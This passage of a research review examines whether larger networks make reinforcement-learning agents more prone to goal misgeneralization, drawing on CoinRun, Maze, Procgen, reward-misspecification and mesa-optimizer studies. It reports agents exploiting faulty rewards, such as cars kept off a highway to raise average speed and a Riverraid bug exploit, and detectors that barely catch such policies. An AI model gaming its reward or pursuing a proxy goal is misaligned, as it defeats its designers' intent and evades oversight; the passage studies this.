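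These designs might also favour different proxies. Averaging a feature map discards most of the information about where things are in the image, which could make "go to the top right corner" harder to learn, whatever the network's size. This isn't certain, because convolutional layers can still pick up absolute position from the padding at the image's edges. The Procgen scores do not measure this effect.

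Even within one design, a larger network does not always perform better. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) describes a research platform based on NetHack, a dungeon game that generates new levels for each game. The paper compares five sizes of the network's final hidden layer. Larger layers improved results when the task was to raise the game score, but not when it was to reach the staircase.

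A smaller network did better in a much simpler game, where agents had to reach a goal in a grid of four small rooms. In *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023) trained agents on 40 tasks that differed in the positions of the doorways, the goal and the agent. They then tested the agents from new starting points, both in familiar layouts and in layouts with the doorways in new places. Over 100 runs, the smaller of two networks scored higher in both tests. The researchers suggest that it may have overfitted less.

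With 100 runs, chance is an unlikely explanation. But the two networks differ more in depth than in size. The researchers made the smaller one by replacing the last three fully connected layers with a single layer, which removes only about 5 percent of the parameters, going by the layer sizes in the paper. They also used a different training method, deep Q-learning (DQN), in which the network learns to estimate the value of each action.

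The small number of training tasks probably doesn't explain the result by itself, because IMPALA did better than the plainer network in CoinRun even with only 100 training levels. A likelier reason is that the grid game requires no visual recognition, since the agent receives separate maps of the walls, the goal and its own position. Much of the challenge in Procgen, as Hilton and colleagues note, is learning to identify basic visual features, and extra channels could help with that.

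### What a Procgen score measures

Most of the evidence in favour of larger networks consists of Procgen scores. Researchers often summarise these scores as a generalization gap, the average return on training levels minus the average return on new ones. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) argues that the gap is hard to interpret without knowing what an agent would score on the same levels by acting at random. Keshari measured this "random floor" for eight games.

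The clearest problem was in Heist, the game that Langosco and colleagues adapted to make Keys and Chests. After 25 million training steps, Keshari's agents averaged 6.94 on training levels, where random play averaged 3.54. On new levels they averaged 3.00 and random play averaged 3.15, so training had no measurable benefit there. One network design had a significantly smaller gap between training and new levels than another, but both scored close to random play on new levels, so the difference was weak evidence that either generalized better. A comparison of network sizes could have the same problem.

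Scores also depended on how the agent chose its actions. In CoinRun, Keshari's agents averaged 5.72 on new levels when they sampled each action from the policy's probabilities. When they always took the most probable action, they averaged 3.57, which was statistically indistinguishable from random play at 3.28. In Miner, a digging game, sampling scored about five times as high as random play, while always taking the most probable action scored lower than random play. Goal tests could be just as sensitive to this choice, so a comparison of network sizes should use the same rule for every network and report it.

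This criticism weakens the results on size only a little. Keshari compared two designs but did not vary their size, and the paper acknowledges that the agents had less training than is standard. Cobbe and colleagues reported return on new levels as well as the gap. Their scale also sets zero at the score of an agent trained without seeing the screen, which in most games is a stricter baseline than random play. The average improvement they found with wider networks is therefore probably real. It may not hold in every game, though, and in Heist even a clear difference between sizes might be weak evidence about competence.

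### Why better play can mean more wrong goals

Goal misgeneralization requires competence, which Shah and colleagues define as a near-optimal score on some non-trivial task in the new setting. A larger network can meet this requirement more often, which would raise the rate of goal misgeneralization even if size had no effect on which goal the network tends to learn.

To see how, let c be the share of test levels on which an agent acts competently, and let g be the share of those on which it pursues the proxy. Assume that it otherwise pursues the intended goal. Then:

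- goal misgeneralization occurs on c × g of the levels
- the agent succeeds on c × (1 − g)
- it fails through incompetence on 1 − c.

Suppose that c is 0.4 for a small network and 0.9 for a large one, while g is 0.5 for both. Goal misgeneralization and success each rise from 20 to 45 percent of levels, and incompetent failures fall from 60 to 10 percent. Someone who counted only goal misgeneralization would wrongly conclude that larger networks favour the proxy. Even if the large network favoured the intended goal, with g at 0.3, goal misgeneralization would still rise from 20 to 27 percent.

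A direct experiment would therefore need to estimate c and g separately on the same test levels. Langosco and colleagues measured competence and missed coins on different sets of levels. This showed that their agents were capable, but the two rates cannot be combined into the shares above. The experiment would also need a separate baseline for each network size, because an agent that survives longer will probably run into more coins by accident.

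Larger networks learn faster, so if researchers compare networks only after equal numbers of training steps, faster learning could explain a difference in goals. Researchers could also compare the networks when they reach the same return in training. If their goals still differed, faster learning would be a less likely explanation.

Such an experiment would take fairly little computing time. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that training an agent on one Procgen game in easy mode takes about 3 hours on a single graphics processor. At that rate, ten runs at each of seven network sizes would take about 210 hours, although the largest networks would take longer to train. Langosco and colleagues have already published their modified games.

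### When the reward itself is wrong

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports the closest existing experiment. The researchers trained agents of different sizes on proxy rewards, which differed from what a designer would want, then measured how well the agents did on the true reward, which measures the designer's aim.

Pan and colleagues built nine pairs of proxy and true rewards in four environments: a traffic simulator, a simulated population during the COVID-19 pandemic, the Atari game Riverraid, and a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Some proxies included the right considerations but gave them the wrong weights. Others used a different measure for the same concept, such as average speed for congestion, or measured it in too small an area.

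Pan and colleagues changed the width and depth of the actor and critic together. Depending on the environment, the largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward, but the true reward fell in five of the nine pairs. In four of those five, the agents' behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size, which the researchers call a phase transition.

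| Environment | Fault in the training reward | Did true reward fall with size? | Was there an abrupt shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed used in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Too little weight on health | No | No |
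| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting included | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk used in place of cost | Yes | No |

In one of the traffic cases, cars on a ramp have to join a highway. The agent controls the acceleration of the self-driving cars, and a model of human driving controls the rest. The true reward favours short commutes, but the agent trains on average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars so that they never merged.

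As a made-up example, suppose 19 cars travel on the highway at 30 metres per second while one car waits on the ramp. The average speed of the 20 cars is 28.5 metres per second. If the waiting car merges, all 20 travel at 25, so the agent gets more reward by keeping that car on the ramp. The people in it then never arrive, and the average commute gets longer.

In the COVID-19 case with no political cost, larger networks tightened social distancing rules earlier. This kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low, but it required strict rules when there was little public sign of infection. In the diabetes case, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin. The patient paid more overall, even after savings on emergency visits.

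In Riverraid, by contrast, both the training reward and the true reward rose with larger networks. The player flies a plane over a river and earns points by destroying enemies. Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and used the ordinary game score as the true reward. Larger networks typically steered better, so although they shot less, they survived much longer and earned points for passing checkpoints. Some agents, however, exploited a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

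Larger networks could work against the designer's aim even when the proxy was not obviously wrong. In most environments, the proxy and true rewards had a strong positive correlation, even when the researchers measured it on the behaviour of fully trained agents. The harm was greatest when the correlation was negative and did not occur when it was very high, but a fairly strong correlation did not always prevent it.

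Pan and colleagues varied other things that can make an agent better at maximising its reward. Finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward in the traffic task while the proxy reward stayed about the same. In the version of Riverraid with too little weight on smooth movement, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training did, after an early period in which both the true and proxy rewards rose.

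The researchers tested whether someone could detect the bad policies without knowing the true reward. Each detector compared a policy's actions with those of a small or medium-sized network that the researchers had judged acceptable. Its score was how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one. Guessing would score 50 percent, and every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task.

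The exact sizes at which behaviour changed are uncertain because the detectors were tested on only 10 to 23 policies for each of five reward pairs, and repeated runs at the same size can differ. Many of the networks were also tiny compared with the Procgen agents. In the average-speed merging task, the network used as the acceptable example had one hidden layer of four units.

All nine pairs are cases of reward misspecification, not goal misgeneralization, so Pan and colleagues' results don't imply that larger networks will more often learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In their harmful cases, getting better at maximising the training reward led to the unwanted behaviour. When the reward is correct and no training level separates the intended goal from the proxy, both earn the same reward, so better maximisation is no reason to expect the network to learn the proxy. If some training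 levels do separate them, pursuing the intended goal earns more, so better maximisation should help.

Their results are more useful as a guide to how size might matter. Larger networks sometimes switched to a different behaviour instead of doing the same thing more skilfully. Researchers who test only two or three sizes could miss such a switch or mistake it for a gradual trend. The effect of size also depended on what happened when an agent pursued the proxy well. Skilful flying in Riverraid raised the game score as a side effect, but skilful control of average speed left a car stranded. Similarly, a larger agent that pursues a proxy more skilfully will earn more true reward in games where pursuing the proxy usually achieves the intended goal along the way, and researchers who look only at its score could wrongly conclude that it has learned the right goal.

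## Why extra capacity could favour either goal

In Pan and colleagues' experiments, larger networks did harm by getting better at earning a faulty reward. This can't happen when the reward is correct, as it is in CoinRun and Maze. Network size can then affect the learned goal only by changing what the network can represent or memorise, which could favour either goal. A larger network might rely on a shortcut and memorise the cases where the shortcut fails. It might also represent an intended goal that is too complicated for a smaller network.

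### Shortcuts and memorised exceptions

The best evidence that size can favour a shortcut comes from image classification. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) used data in which an irrelevant feature usually gives the right answer. In one task, a network labelled photographs of celebrities as blonde or not blonde, and hair colour was correlated with gender. In the other, it distinguished waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appeared against water. Gender and background correspond to a proxy goal in reinforcement learning. Blonde men and waterbirds on land are exceptions to these correlations, like CoinRun levels where the coin is away from the wall.

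Average accuracy can hide failures on rare groups, so the researchers measured worst-group error, the highest error rate among all combinations of label and irrelevant feature. They also reweighted the training examples so that each group counted equally.

The experiment on celebrity photographs used a small convolutional network with widths from 1 to 96. The narrowest network got 25.6 percent of the worst group wrong on new photographs. As width increased, the error on the training photographs fell to zero and the average error on new ones also fell, but worst-group error rose above 60 percent. The experiment on birds used a simpler model, a linear classifier on randomly combined image features. Worst-group error was lowest, at 26.6 percent, with 90 of these features. Models large enough to fit all the training data had a worst-group error of at least 42.4 percent.

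The wide networks labelled the blonde men in the training set correctly but mislabelled most new ones, so they had apparently memorised those photographs instead of learning to recognise hair colour. To find out when this happens, Sagawa and colleagues generated artificial data with features they could control. Extra size increased worst-group error only when exceptions were rare and the shortcut was a clearer signal than the true feature. When exceptions were as common as ordinary examples, the largest models did better on the worst group than any small one. Extra size also no longer increased the error when they replaced the shortcut with noise.

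One proposed explanation is that, of all the ways to fit the training data perfectly, training tends to find the one that memorises the fewest examples. Suppose there are 1,000 training images and the shortcut gives the wrong label on 100 of them, the exceptions. The true feature is noisier and gives the wrong label on 200, spread evenly, so it fails on 20 percent of the exceptions and 20 percent of the other images. A large network can reach zero error with either feature by memorising the images that feature gets wrong. The shortcut leaves fewer images to memorise, so the network learns the shortcut and will mislabel new exceptions, which it has not memorised.

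A small network that cannot memorise anything has to accept some errors. With reweighting, the 100 exceptions together count as much as the other 900 images. The shortcut gets all the exceptions wrong and all the other images right, so its weighted error is 50 percent, while the true feature has an error of 20 percent. The small network therefore learns the true feature. Without reweighting, the shortcut has an error of 10 percent, so the small network, like a large one, learns the shortcut. This matches Sagawa and colleagues' finding that worst-group error was high at every network size when they trained without reweighting.

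The example also suggests a remedy. If we keep the 100 exceptions and only 100 of the other images, a network that uses the true feature has to memorise 40 images, while one that uses the shortcut still has to memorise 100, so even a large network should learn the true feature. Sagawa and colleagues tried this with the celebrity photographs, keeping only 3.4 percent of the data to balance the groups. A large network then had a worst-group error of 15.1 percent, compared with 25.6 percent for the best small network on the full data. With balanced groups, larger networks did better both on average and on the worst group.

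The researchers proved a version of their explanation for linear classifiers that have extra, meaningless inputs they can use to memorise examples. Training favours small weights, and memorising an example takes weight. Relying on the shortcut therefore takes more weight as the number of exceptions grows, while relying on a noisy true feature takes more weight as the whole training set grows. If exceptions make up no more than one example in 2,001 and the shortcut is nearly free of noise, a large enough model gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong. Under similar conditions, a model with no extra inputs gets less than a quarter wrong if it is trained with reweighting.

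### What later theory assumes about width

Later work has found other reasons for networks to learn shortcuts that don't depend on reweighting. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied models that predict a number from a core feature, which determines the answer, and a spurious feature, which is only correlated with it. They measured reliance on the spurious feature by replacing the core feature with an unrelated one and checking whether the model's output still tracked the original answer. This is like replacing the boat in a picture with a truck while keeping the blue background that usually goes with boats.

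Plain linear regression does not rely on the spurious feature, on average. It starts to when training also penalises large weights, a form of regularization. The penalty is usually the sum of the squared weights. If the core and spurious features are nearly identical, a weight of 1 on the core feature gives a penalty of 1, while a weight of 0.5 on each gives nearly the same predictions with a penalty of only 0.5. The penalty therefore favours spreading weight onto the spurious feature.

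Bombari and Mondelli then showed that a very wide network behaves as if it had such a penalty even when nobody has added one. Their network has a fixed random first layer, and training sets only the weights that combine its outputs. For new inputs, it makes almost the same predictions as a linear regression with a penalty of

λ_eff = 2d·m / n + 2d·λ / (a·p).

Here λ is the penalty the designer chose, d is the number of values in each feature, n is the number of training examples, and p is the network's width. The constants m and a depend on the function each unit applies to its input, and m is larger when that function is further from a straight line. The first term remains even when λ is zero.

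The result assumes that the width grows faster than the number of training examples. Under that assumption, the first term doesn't depend on width, and the second shrinks as the network gets wider. The theory therefore explains why a very wide network relies on a shortcut that plain linear regression ignores, but it doesn't imply that making such a network even wider will increase that reliance. The effect can also depend heavily on the activation function. In the researchers' experiments, a nearly linear one almost eliminated it.

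A third result concerns the order in which a network learns features. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a small batch of examples. Each input is a long list of values, each either +1 or −1. The correct label depends on whether the first two values differ, a function called exclusive or (XOR), so neither value alone helps predict the label. The third value is a shortcut that matches the label on most examples.

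The network learns the shortcut first because the third value predicts the label by itself, so training can strengthen it from the start. The weights for XOR can grow at a similar percentage rate, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about the square root of the input's length. Once the shortcut gives the right answer on nearly every example, those examples produce little error, so they do little to strengthen XOR. If exceptions are rare enough, the network ends up right on almost all ordinary examples and wrong on almost all exceptions, even after enough training to have learned XOR if the shortcut had been absent.

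The proof holds for any width from a power of the logarithm of the input's length up to a power of the length itself. It gives the same outcome across that range, so it provides no reason to expect a wide network to learn the shortcut more often than a narrow one.

The share of exceptions matters more. In simulations where it was large enough, the weights for XOR eventually overtook those for the shortcut. A simplified calculation for one unit shows how much slower this is when exceptions are rare. If λ now stands for the share of exceptions, the weights for XOR grow at the rate

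R = 2λ(1 − λ) · ln((1 − λ)/λ).

R is about 0.40 with 10 percent exceptions and about 0.09 with 1 percent, so XOR takes more than four times as long to catch up at the lower rate. With no exceptions, XOR never catches up. The network in the simulations also kept the shortcut after learning XOR, with some units specialising in each.

### Whether memorisation matters in reinforcement learning

None of these studies trained an agent to play a game, so applying them to goal misgeneralization is an inference. The memorisation argument seems to apply poorly. In the standard CoinRun experiment, the coin is at the wall in every training level. Running right therefore always leads to the coin, leaving no exceptions for a larger network to memorise. Similarly, in the example with 1,000 images, networks of every size would learn the shortcut if it never failed.

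Experimenters create exceptions by mixing in levels with the coin elsewhere. If the game generates a new level for every episode, memorising an exception is useless because that level will not come back. A network can do better on the next exception only by learning something that applies to new levels, such as how to locate the coin.

Experimenters often train on a fixed set of levels. Langosco and colleagues used 100,000, and if 1 percent had the coin elsewhere, there would be 1,000 exceptions. Memorising a level is harder than memorising a photograph, because an agent that sees one frame at a time has to recognise the level from many different frames and take a suitable action in each. Cobbe and colleagues' results suggest that agents gain little from memorising when the training set is as large as 100,000 levels. With only a few hundred levels, where agents overfit strongly, a large network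 might well memorise the handful of exceptions and keep running right everywhere else.

If memorisation drives the effect of network size, larger networks should follow the proxy more often than smaller ones when the training set is small and fixed. The difference should shrink as the number of training levels grows, if the share of exceptions stays constant. A difference that persisted with endless new levels would need another explanation.

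Ordinary reinforcement learning also has no equivalent of Sagawa and colleagues' reweighting. A rare kind of level contributes to training roughly in proportion to how often it appears, although levels where the agent does unexpectedly badly can have more influence. Sagawa and colleagues' results without reweighting are therefore probably the closer comparison. In those results, size made little difference because the networks learned the shortcut anyway.

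The learning-order argument applies better here, because LaBonte and Muthukumar's network, like the agent, received new examples at every step. "Go right" resembles their shortcut because it works early and doesn't require the agent to find anything. When the coin is out of view, as it often is, the agent has no better cue than the direction in which levels usually run.

A shortcut may be even harder to train out of an agent than out of a classifier. A classifier receives the correct label for every exception, whatever it guessed, whereas an agent that runs past the coin learns only that this attempt earned nothing. It has to reach the coin, by accident or through exploration, to learn that doing so is rewarded. This difference would help explain why proxies persist in reinforcement learning, but again it applies to networks of any size.

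### Fewer parameters for a simpler goal

Another argument for the proxy is based on how many parameters each goal needs. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post from 2022, summarises a discussion between two researchers, Julian and Stefan, who suggest that "go to the end of the level" takes fewer parameters to encode than "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level". Parameters that a goal doesn't use can take many values without changing the agent's behaviour, so a simpler goal occupies a larger region of the space of possible networks. Training should then be more likely to end up in that region.

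This is a reason to expect simple goals, but it doesn't clearly imply that network size matters. Suppose the proxy fixes 10 parameters and the intended goal fixes 12. In a network with 100 parameters, they leave 90 and 88 free, and in a network with 1,000, they leave 990 and 988 free. The proxy leaves two more parameters free in both cases. Size would matter if larger networks could encode one of the goals with fewer parameters, but we can't tell from this argument whether they can.

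Julian and Stefan had no time to test the idea, but they proposed experiments, such as disturbing a trained network slightly, retraining it many times, and examining how the solutions spread out. A reader replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than how much room each solution occupies. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof supports this reply, since in their setting the shortcut prevails because it grows first.

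### When a small network cannot represent the intended goal

Extra capacity could also have the opposite effect, because a network can't learn a goal it can't represent. The XOR problem illustrates this. Each unit in LaBonte and Muthukumar's network computes a weighted sum of the input and outputs zero if the sum is negative, so if an input activates a unit, the same input with every sign reversed can't activate it.

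An input and its opposite always have the same XOR label, because reversing every sign doesn't change whether the first two values differ. The network needs at least two units to handle such a pair with one label and two more to handle a pair with the other, so XOR requires at least four. The shortcut needs only two, one for each value of the third input. A network with two or three units can therefore learn the shortcut perfectly but cannot learn XOR, the intended function. A fourth unit makes learning XOR possible but not likely, since the proof shows that much wider networks still learn the shortcut when exceptions are rare.

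If agents work in the same way, extra capacity should help the intended goal up to some minimum size and have little effect beyond it. In CoinRun, a network of that size would have to be able to recognise the coin, work out how to reach it, and prioritise it over running right. A network might do the first two but lack a good rule for the third. It would then sometimes pursue the coin and sometimes the wall, depending on which features of the level influenced it more.

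The maze agent behaves somewhat like this, and researchers have disagreed about whether its size is the reason. Peli and Alex, who had both worked on the original study, examined in a follow-up what made the mouse choose the cheese over the corner. The best single predictor was how close the cheese was to the top right of the maze, which predicted the choice correctly in 77.5 percent of mazes, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing "cheese". The distance from the decision square to the corner was no better than guessing. They also found only weak evidence for an influence reported earlier, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. Leaving it out did not reduce accuracy in a second batch of 10,000 runs.

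They suggest that the network contains several simple tendencies, each becoming stronger when the maze resembles the situations that training rewarded. Mini and colleagues had similarly concluded that the agent's goals were richer than a combination of one goal for the cheese and one for the corner. They had expected to find those two goals, and at first they dismissed mazes that didn't fit as exceptions.

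A reader objected in the comments on the follow-up that the network was too weak to support conclusions about more capable agents. The reader argued that a network that had learned an explicit path-finding algorithm would get the cheese more often and would look more like an agent with a single goal. Alex replied that the network was strong enough for its task. It got the cheese in nearly every training episode, and so did a version that Langosco and colleagues had trained with a quarter as many channels in each layer. By that measure, the network had at least four times as many channels as it needed. Alex also thought that a larger network of the same design would not learn to search, because the design is poorly suited to it.

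Another participant thought the simple training task was a more likely cause than the network's size. The first reader then predicted that modest changes to training, such as putting the cheese in the lower right corner in some levels, would produce an agent that nearly always found the cheese. Alex doubted that such changes would be enough. Even the agent trained with cheese anywhere in a 15 by 15 region sometimes went to the corner, although that region covered every square in many mazes. But Alex agreed that scattering the cheese over 25 random squares had a good chance of producing something closer to a pure cheese-finder.

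The task seems the better explanation. In almost every training maze with a decision square, that square was inside the five-by-five region, so the cheese, the corner and the mouse were close together when the mouse had to choose. The agent never had to learn what to do when they were far apart, and a larger network would have had no more information about that situation.

The narrow network doesn't completely rule out size, however. Its success in training shows that it had enough capacity to earn the reward, but an agent can do that without a good rule for choosing between distant goals. Running both networks on the same 5,239 mazes would show whether they choose differently. The two sides discussed a bet on DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment. The reader offered even odds that it would get the cheese in more than 90 percent of test mazes, a result Alex would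 have found somewhat surprising. That experiment would change the architecture and the training method as well as the number of parameters, so it wouldn't isolate the effect of size.

### When capacity makes search possible

Size could also determine whether a network searches for ways to reach a goal. Hubinger and colleagues expect greater model capacity to make training more likely to produce a mesa-optimizer, which is a network that itself performs such a search. They use "model capacity" to mean the range of algorithms training can find, and a broader range is more likely to include a search algorithm. They also expect memory to help, because it lets a network store intermediate results and continue a computation over several steps.

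A tight limit on size can also favour search. A small network has to compress its policy, and a search algorithm can be a very compact way to produce complicated behaviour. For example, the directions through one long maze may take more space to write down than a procedure for finding a path through any maze. More capacity therefore makes search easier to represent, but weakens the pressure to use it instead of memorising many responses.

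Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain why varied tasks should favour search. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of options that remain. Training has P bits to spend, and the agent will face N environments, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can spend its bits on tuning the policy for each environment, or on building a network that does x bits of searching for itself whenever it acts. Building such a network costs f(x) bits. The remainder, P − f(x), has to be divided among N environments, but the network can apply all x bits to whichever environment it is in. Each environment therefore receives

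(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Without search, x is zero and each environment gets P/N. Search is worthwhile if it raises the total, which happens when N·x, the benefit across all the environments, is greater than f(x), the bits of training needed to build the search once. If f is smooth and rises ever more steeply, the best x is the point where one more bit of search would take N more bits of training, unless training runs out of bits first.

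As a made-up example, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x².

| Environments (N) | Best amount of search (x) | Tuning per environment | Total with search | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

With 10 environments, search adds almost nothing. With 200, training does best by spending everything on it.

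The model depends on strong assumptions. Real levels overlap a lot, and a rule such as "jump over obstacles" works in most of them, so the effective number of environments in CoinRun may be far smaller than the number of levels. The model also assumes that search is equally hard to build however many environments there are, that bits from training and bits from search add up, and that training finds the best division between them. The last assumption is doubtful because training improves a network in small steps. Half of a search algorithm may be useless, in which case nothing would lead training towards the complete one. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe the formula as a toy model.

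Network size does not appear in the formula, but a larger network could lower f(x) by making a search algorithm easier to find, or it could raise the maximum amount of search the network can do before each action.

The Sokoban experiments support some of these expectations, since the clearest evidence of planning comes from networks with memory and repeated computation. But the network that Taufeeque and colleagues identified as a mesa-optimizer is smaller than the maze agent and uses a design from 2019. Hubinger and colleagues had expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of that year, and thought that producing it in a system of the time would probably take an artificial setup. Their expectation was not entirely wrong, because the design suits planning, but a very large network was clearly unnecessary. Testing the formula would require training the same network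 on different numbers of levels and measuring how much of its success depends on search.

### Which goal a searching network would pursue

Search makes an agent better at reaching its goal, whether or not that goal is the intended one. Hubinger and colleagues describe a large capacity as "both a blessing and a curse". A network with too little capacity may be able to represent the intended goal only approximately, and more capacity reduces that error. But more capacity also makes a mesa-optimizer more likely, and a mesa-optimizer could use search to pursue the wrong goal competently.

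They give several reasons to expect a proxy even when the network could represent the intended goal. Many proxies usually fit the training data, so some are likely to be simpler than the intended goal. A proxy can also save computation. For example, humans evolved to avoid pain, so they don't have to work out how each injury would affect their chances of having descendants. Similarly, an agent that values keys for their own sake doesn't have to work out each time whether a key will open a chest.

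This second reason implies that limited computation favours proxies. A network that can compute more before each action has less need of a ready-made proxy for the intended goal. Adding parameters does not always help, since a wider network may compute more at each layer without being able to perform more reasoning steps in sequence. Depth, memory and repeated computation seem more relevant than the parameter count.

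Hubinger and colleagues also expect networks to learn proxies first. A network that pursues only a proxy has to model how its actions affect the proxy, while one that pursues the intended goal through the proxy also has to model how the proxy affects the goal. Training improves a network piece by piece, so it will tend to produce the first model before the second is of any use. The XOR result shows a similar order in a network that does no searching, which later learns the intended function only if exceptions are common enough. The length of training and how much it penalises the proxy can therefore matter as much as capacity.

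The Sokoban planner, which usually finds the shorter route without comparing lengths, may be an example of an approximate goal. A larger network might represent length directly, but training might not push it to do so, since the cruder method already earns nearly all the reward.

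## How varied training levels separate the goal from the proxy

Training levels can vary in layout, with different platforms, walls and monsters, or in the feature that separates the intended goal from the proxy, such as the position of the coin. Varied layouts improve the agent's skill, but they don't make training favour the coin over the wall if running right always leads to both.

In CoinRun's original design, the layout changes from level to level but the coin is always on the far right. Cobbe and colleagues found that with enough training levels, agents learn a nearly optimal policy for all such levels. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 of these levels, and the agents ran past the coin. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with almost 100 million levels, and their agents also ran to the end. The two groups used different training methods, so the comparison is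 not controlled, but it gives no sign that extra layouts correct the goal.

Varying the coin's position isn't enough without varied layouts either. Cobbe and colleagues also built CoinRun-Platforms, which scatters several coins at random and sometimes requires an agent to retrace its steps. Running right is a poor strategy there, but the agents still overfitted strongly to their training levels. Agents also overfitted in a simple maze game, where OpenAI's *The generalization challenge* reports a sizeable gap in performance between familiar and new levels even after training on 20,000 mazes. Such an agent may know what to look for but lack the skill to reach it in a new level.

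### Moving the coin

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of Langosco and colleagues' paper, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) tested how often the coin's position has to vary during training for agents to learn to pursue it. They trained CoinRun agents with the coin at a random position 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of the time. They then tested every agent on levels where the coin was always at a random position, and counted how often the agent reached the end without the coin.

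This happened less often when more of the coins in training were randomly placed, and even a very small share made a large difference. One reader of jbkjr and Langosco's post on the same experiment interpreted the chart as showing that randomly placed coins in 2 percent of cases cut the failure rate to a third. In later grid worlds, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ordinary training needed a share of about 1 to 10 percent.

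Following the proxy made the agent miss its reward in less than 2 percent of training episodes, because many random coins lie in its path as it runs right. The paper *CoinRun* reports that an agent trained only on the usual levels picked up 59 percent of randomly placed coins, apparently by accident. If the coins in the sweep fell in similar places, an agent that ignored them would have missed its reward in fewer than 1 in 100 training episodes.

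Agents that trained with more random coins also died or got stuck more often. The same reader suggested that these agents had learned that running to the right wasn't enough, but weren't yet competent at anything more complicated. The way failures are counted could also contribute, because an agent that tries for an awkwardly placed coin and never reaches it counts as stuck, while one that runs past the same coin to the end counts as pursuing the wrong goal. So some of the fall in goal misgeneralization may be a change from one kind of failure to another.

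Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could be from the end, instead of how often it moved. In one version, they placed coins 80, 90 or 100 percent of the way along the level. This was enough for the agents to learn, on average over 10 training runs, to collect coins anywhere in the level. In their published videos, agents from both kinds of training dodge monsters and obstacles, so they seem to differ in goal rather than skill.

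These agents had never seen a coin in the first four fifths of a level. They may have coped with coins there because CoinRun shows only the part of the level around the agent. A coin 30 percent of the way along looks much like one 80 percent of the way along, so an agent that has learned to collect any coin that comes into view doesn't need to learn anything else. If so, a little variety in coin position during training has a large effect because the agent can't see how far along the level a coin is.

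### Whether the agent notices the coin

Langosco and colleagues' agents missed fewer coins than a policy that couldn't see the coin, even when they had trained only with the coin at the end. The agents apparently remained somewhat sensitive to the coin even though training never required it, and the randomly placed coins in the sweep could then have strengthened that sensitivity.

Shah and colleagues got a different result when they tested agents that had trained with the coin at the end and made the coin invisible. The agents earned almost the same reward as before, which suggests that they had been hitting coins by chance. The test is strong because the same agent plays both versions, so its skill at surviving cannot explain a difference between them.

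A third comparison, in *CoinRun*, is harder to interpret. The baseline is a policy that switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. It collected 55.5 percent of randomly placed coins, compared with 59.1 percent for the trained agent. The gap is too large to be due to chance if both played the same 50,000 test levels. But the paper gives another plausible explanation, which is that the trained agent also avoids monsters and lava, so it travels further and runs into more coins. The paper's figures differ a lot from those of Langosco and colleagues, one of whom confirmed that they had used a different baseline.

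The disagreement may reflect differences between the agents, since Shah and colleagues' agents had memory, were trained with a different algorithm and saw far more levels. Either way, the coin's influence was small. An agent slightly influenced by the coin still pursues the wall much more than the coin, but it may need fewer levels that distinguish the two to change its goal than an agent the coin doesn't influence at all.

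### When location is an imperfect guide

In Maze, Langosco and colleagues varied the size of the region at the top right where the cheese could appear, from 1 to 15 squares on a side. When the region is one square, the cheese is always in the corner. When it is larger, the cheese is often somewhere else, and an agent that goes to the corner and stops will miss it. The agents still used location even when it did not perfectly predict where the cheese was.

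Mini and colleagues examined agents from this sweep. Those trained with regions of one or two squares on a side never went after cheese outside the five-by-five area at the top right. The agent trained with a five-by-five region usually did, but it went somewhere other than the cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes that forced a choice.

They also fitted a statistical model to the choices of each of the 13 agents with a region three to 15 squares on a side, using about 550 mazes per agent. Every agent was less likely to reach cheese that was farther from the top right corner, after allowing for the cheese's distance from the point where the routes divide. Lack of skill probably does not explain this, because the mouse starts at the bottom left, so cheese far from the top right corner is often closer to the start.

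This effect did not clearly weaken as the region grew. The coefficient was negative for every region. It was −1.94 for the three-by-three region, −1.73 for the 15-by-15 region, and between −1.21 and −2.29 for the others. Mini and colleagues warn against relying on the size of such coefficients, and there was only one agent for each region, so noise could hide a gradual decline.

Varying the target's position had much less effect here than in CoinRun, even though the cheese was moved in nearly every training maze and the coin in only a few percent of levels. This may be because going towards the corner was still useful. With a five-by-five region, heading for the corner brings the mouse within a few squares of the cheese, and it then needs only to notice cheese that is close by. Even with a 15-by-15 region, going up and to the right is a good first guess from the bottom left. In most training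 mazes, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner require different moves only near the end of the route, so training rarely penalises an agent for setting out towards the corner.

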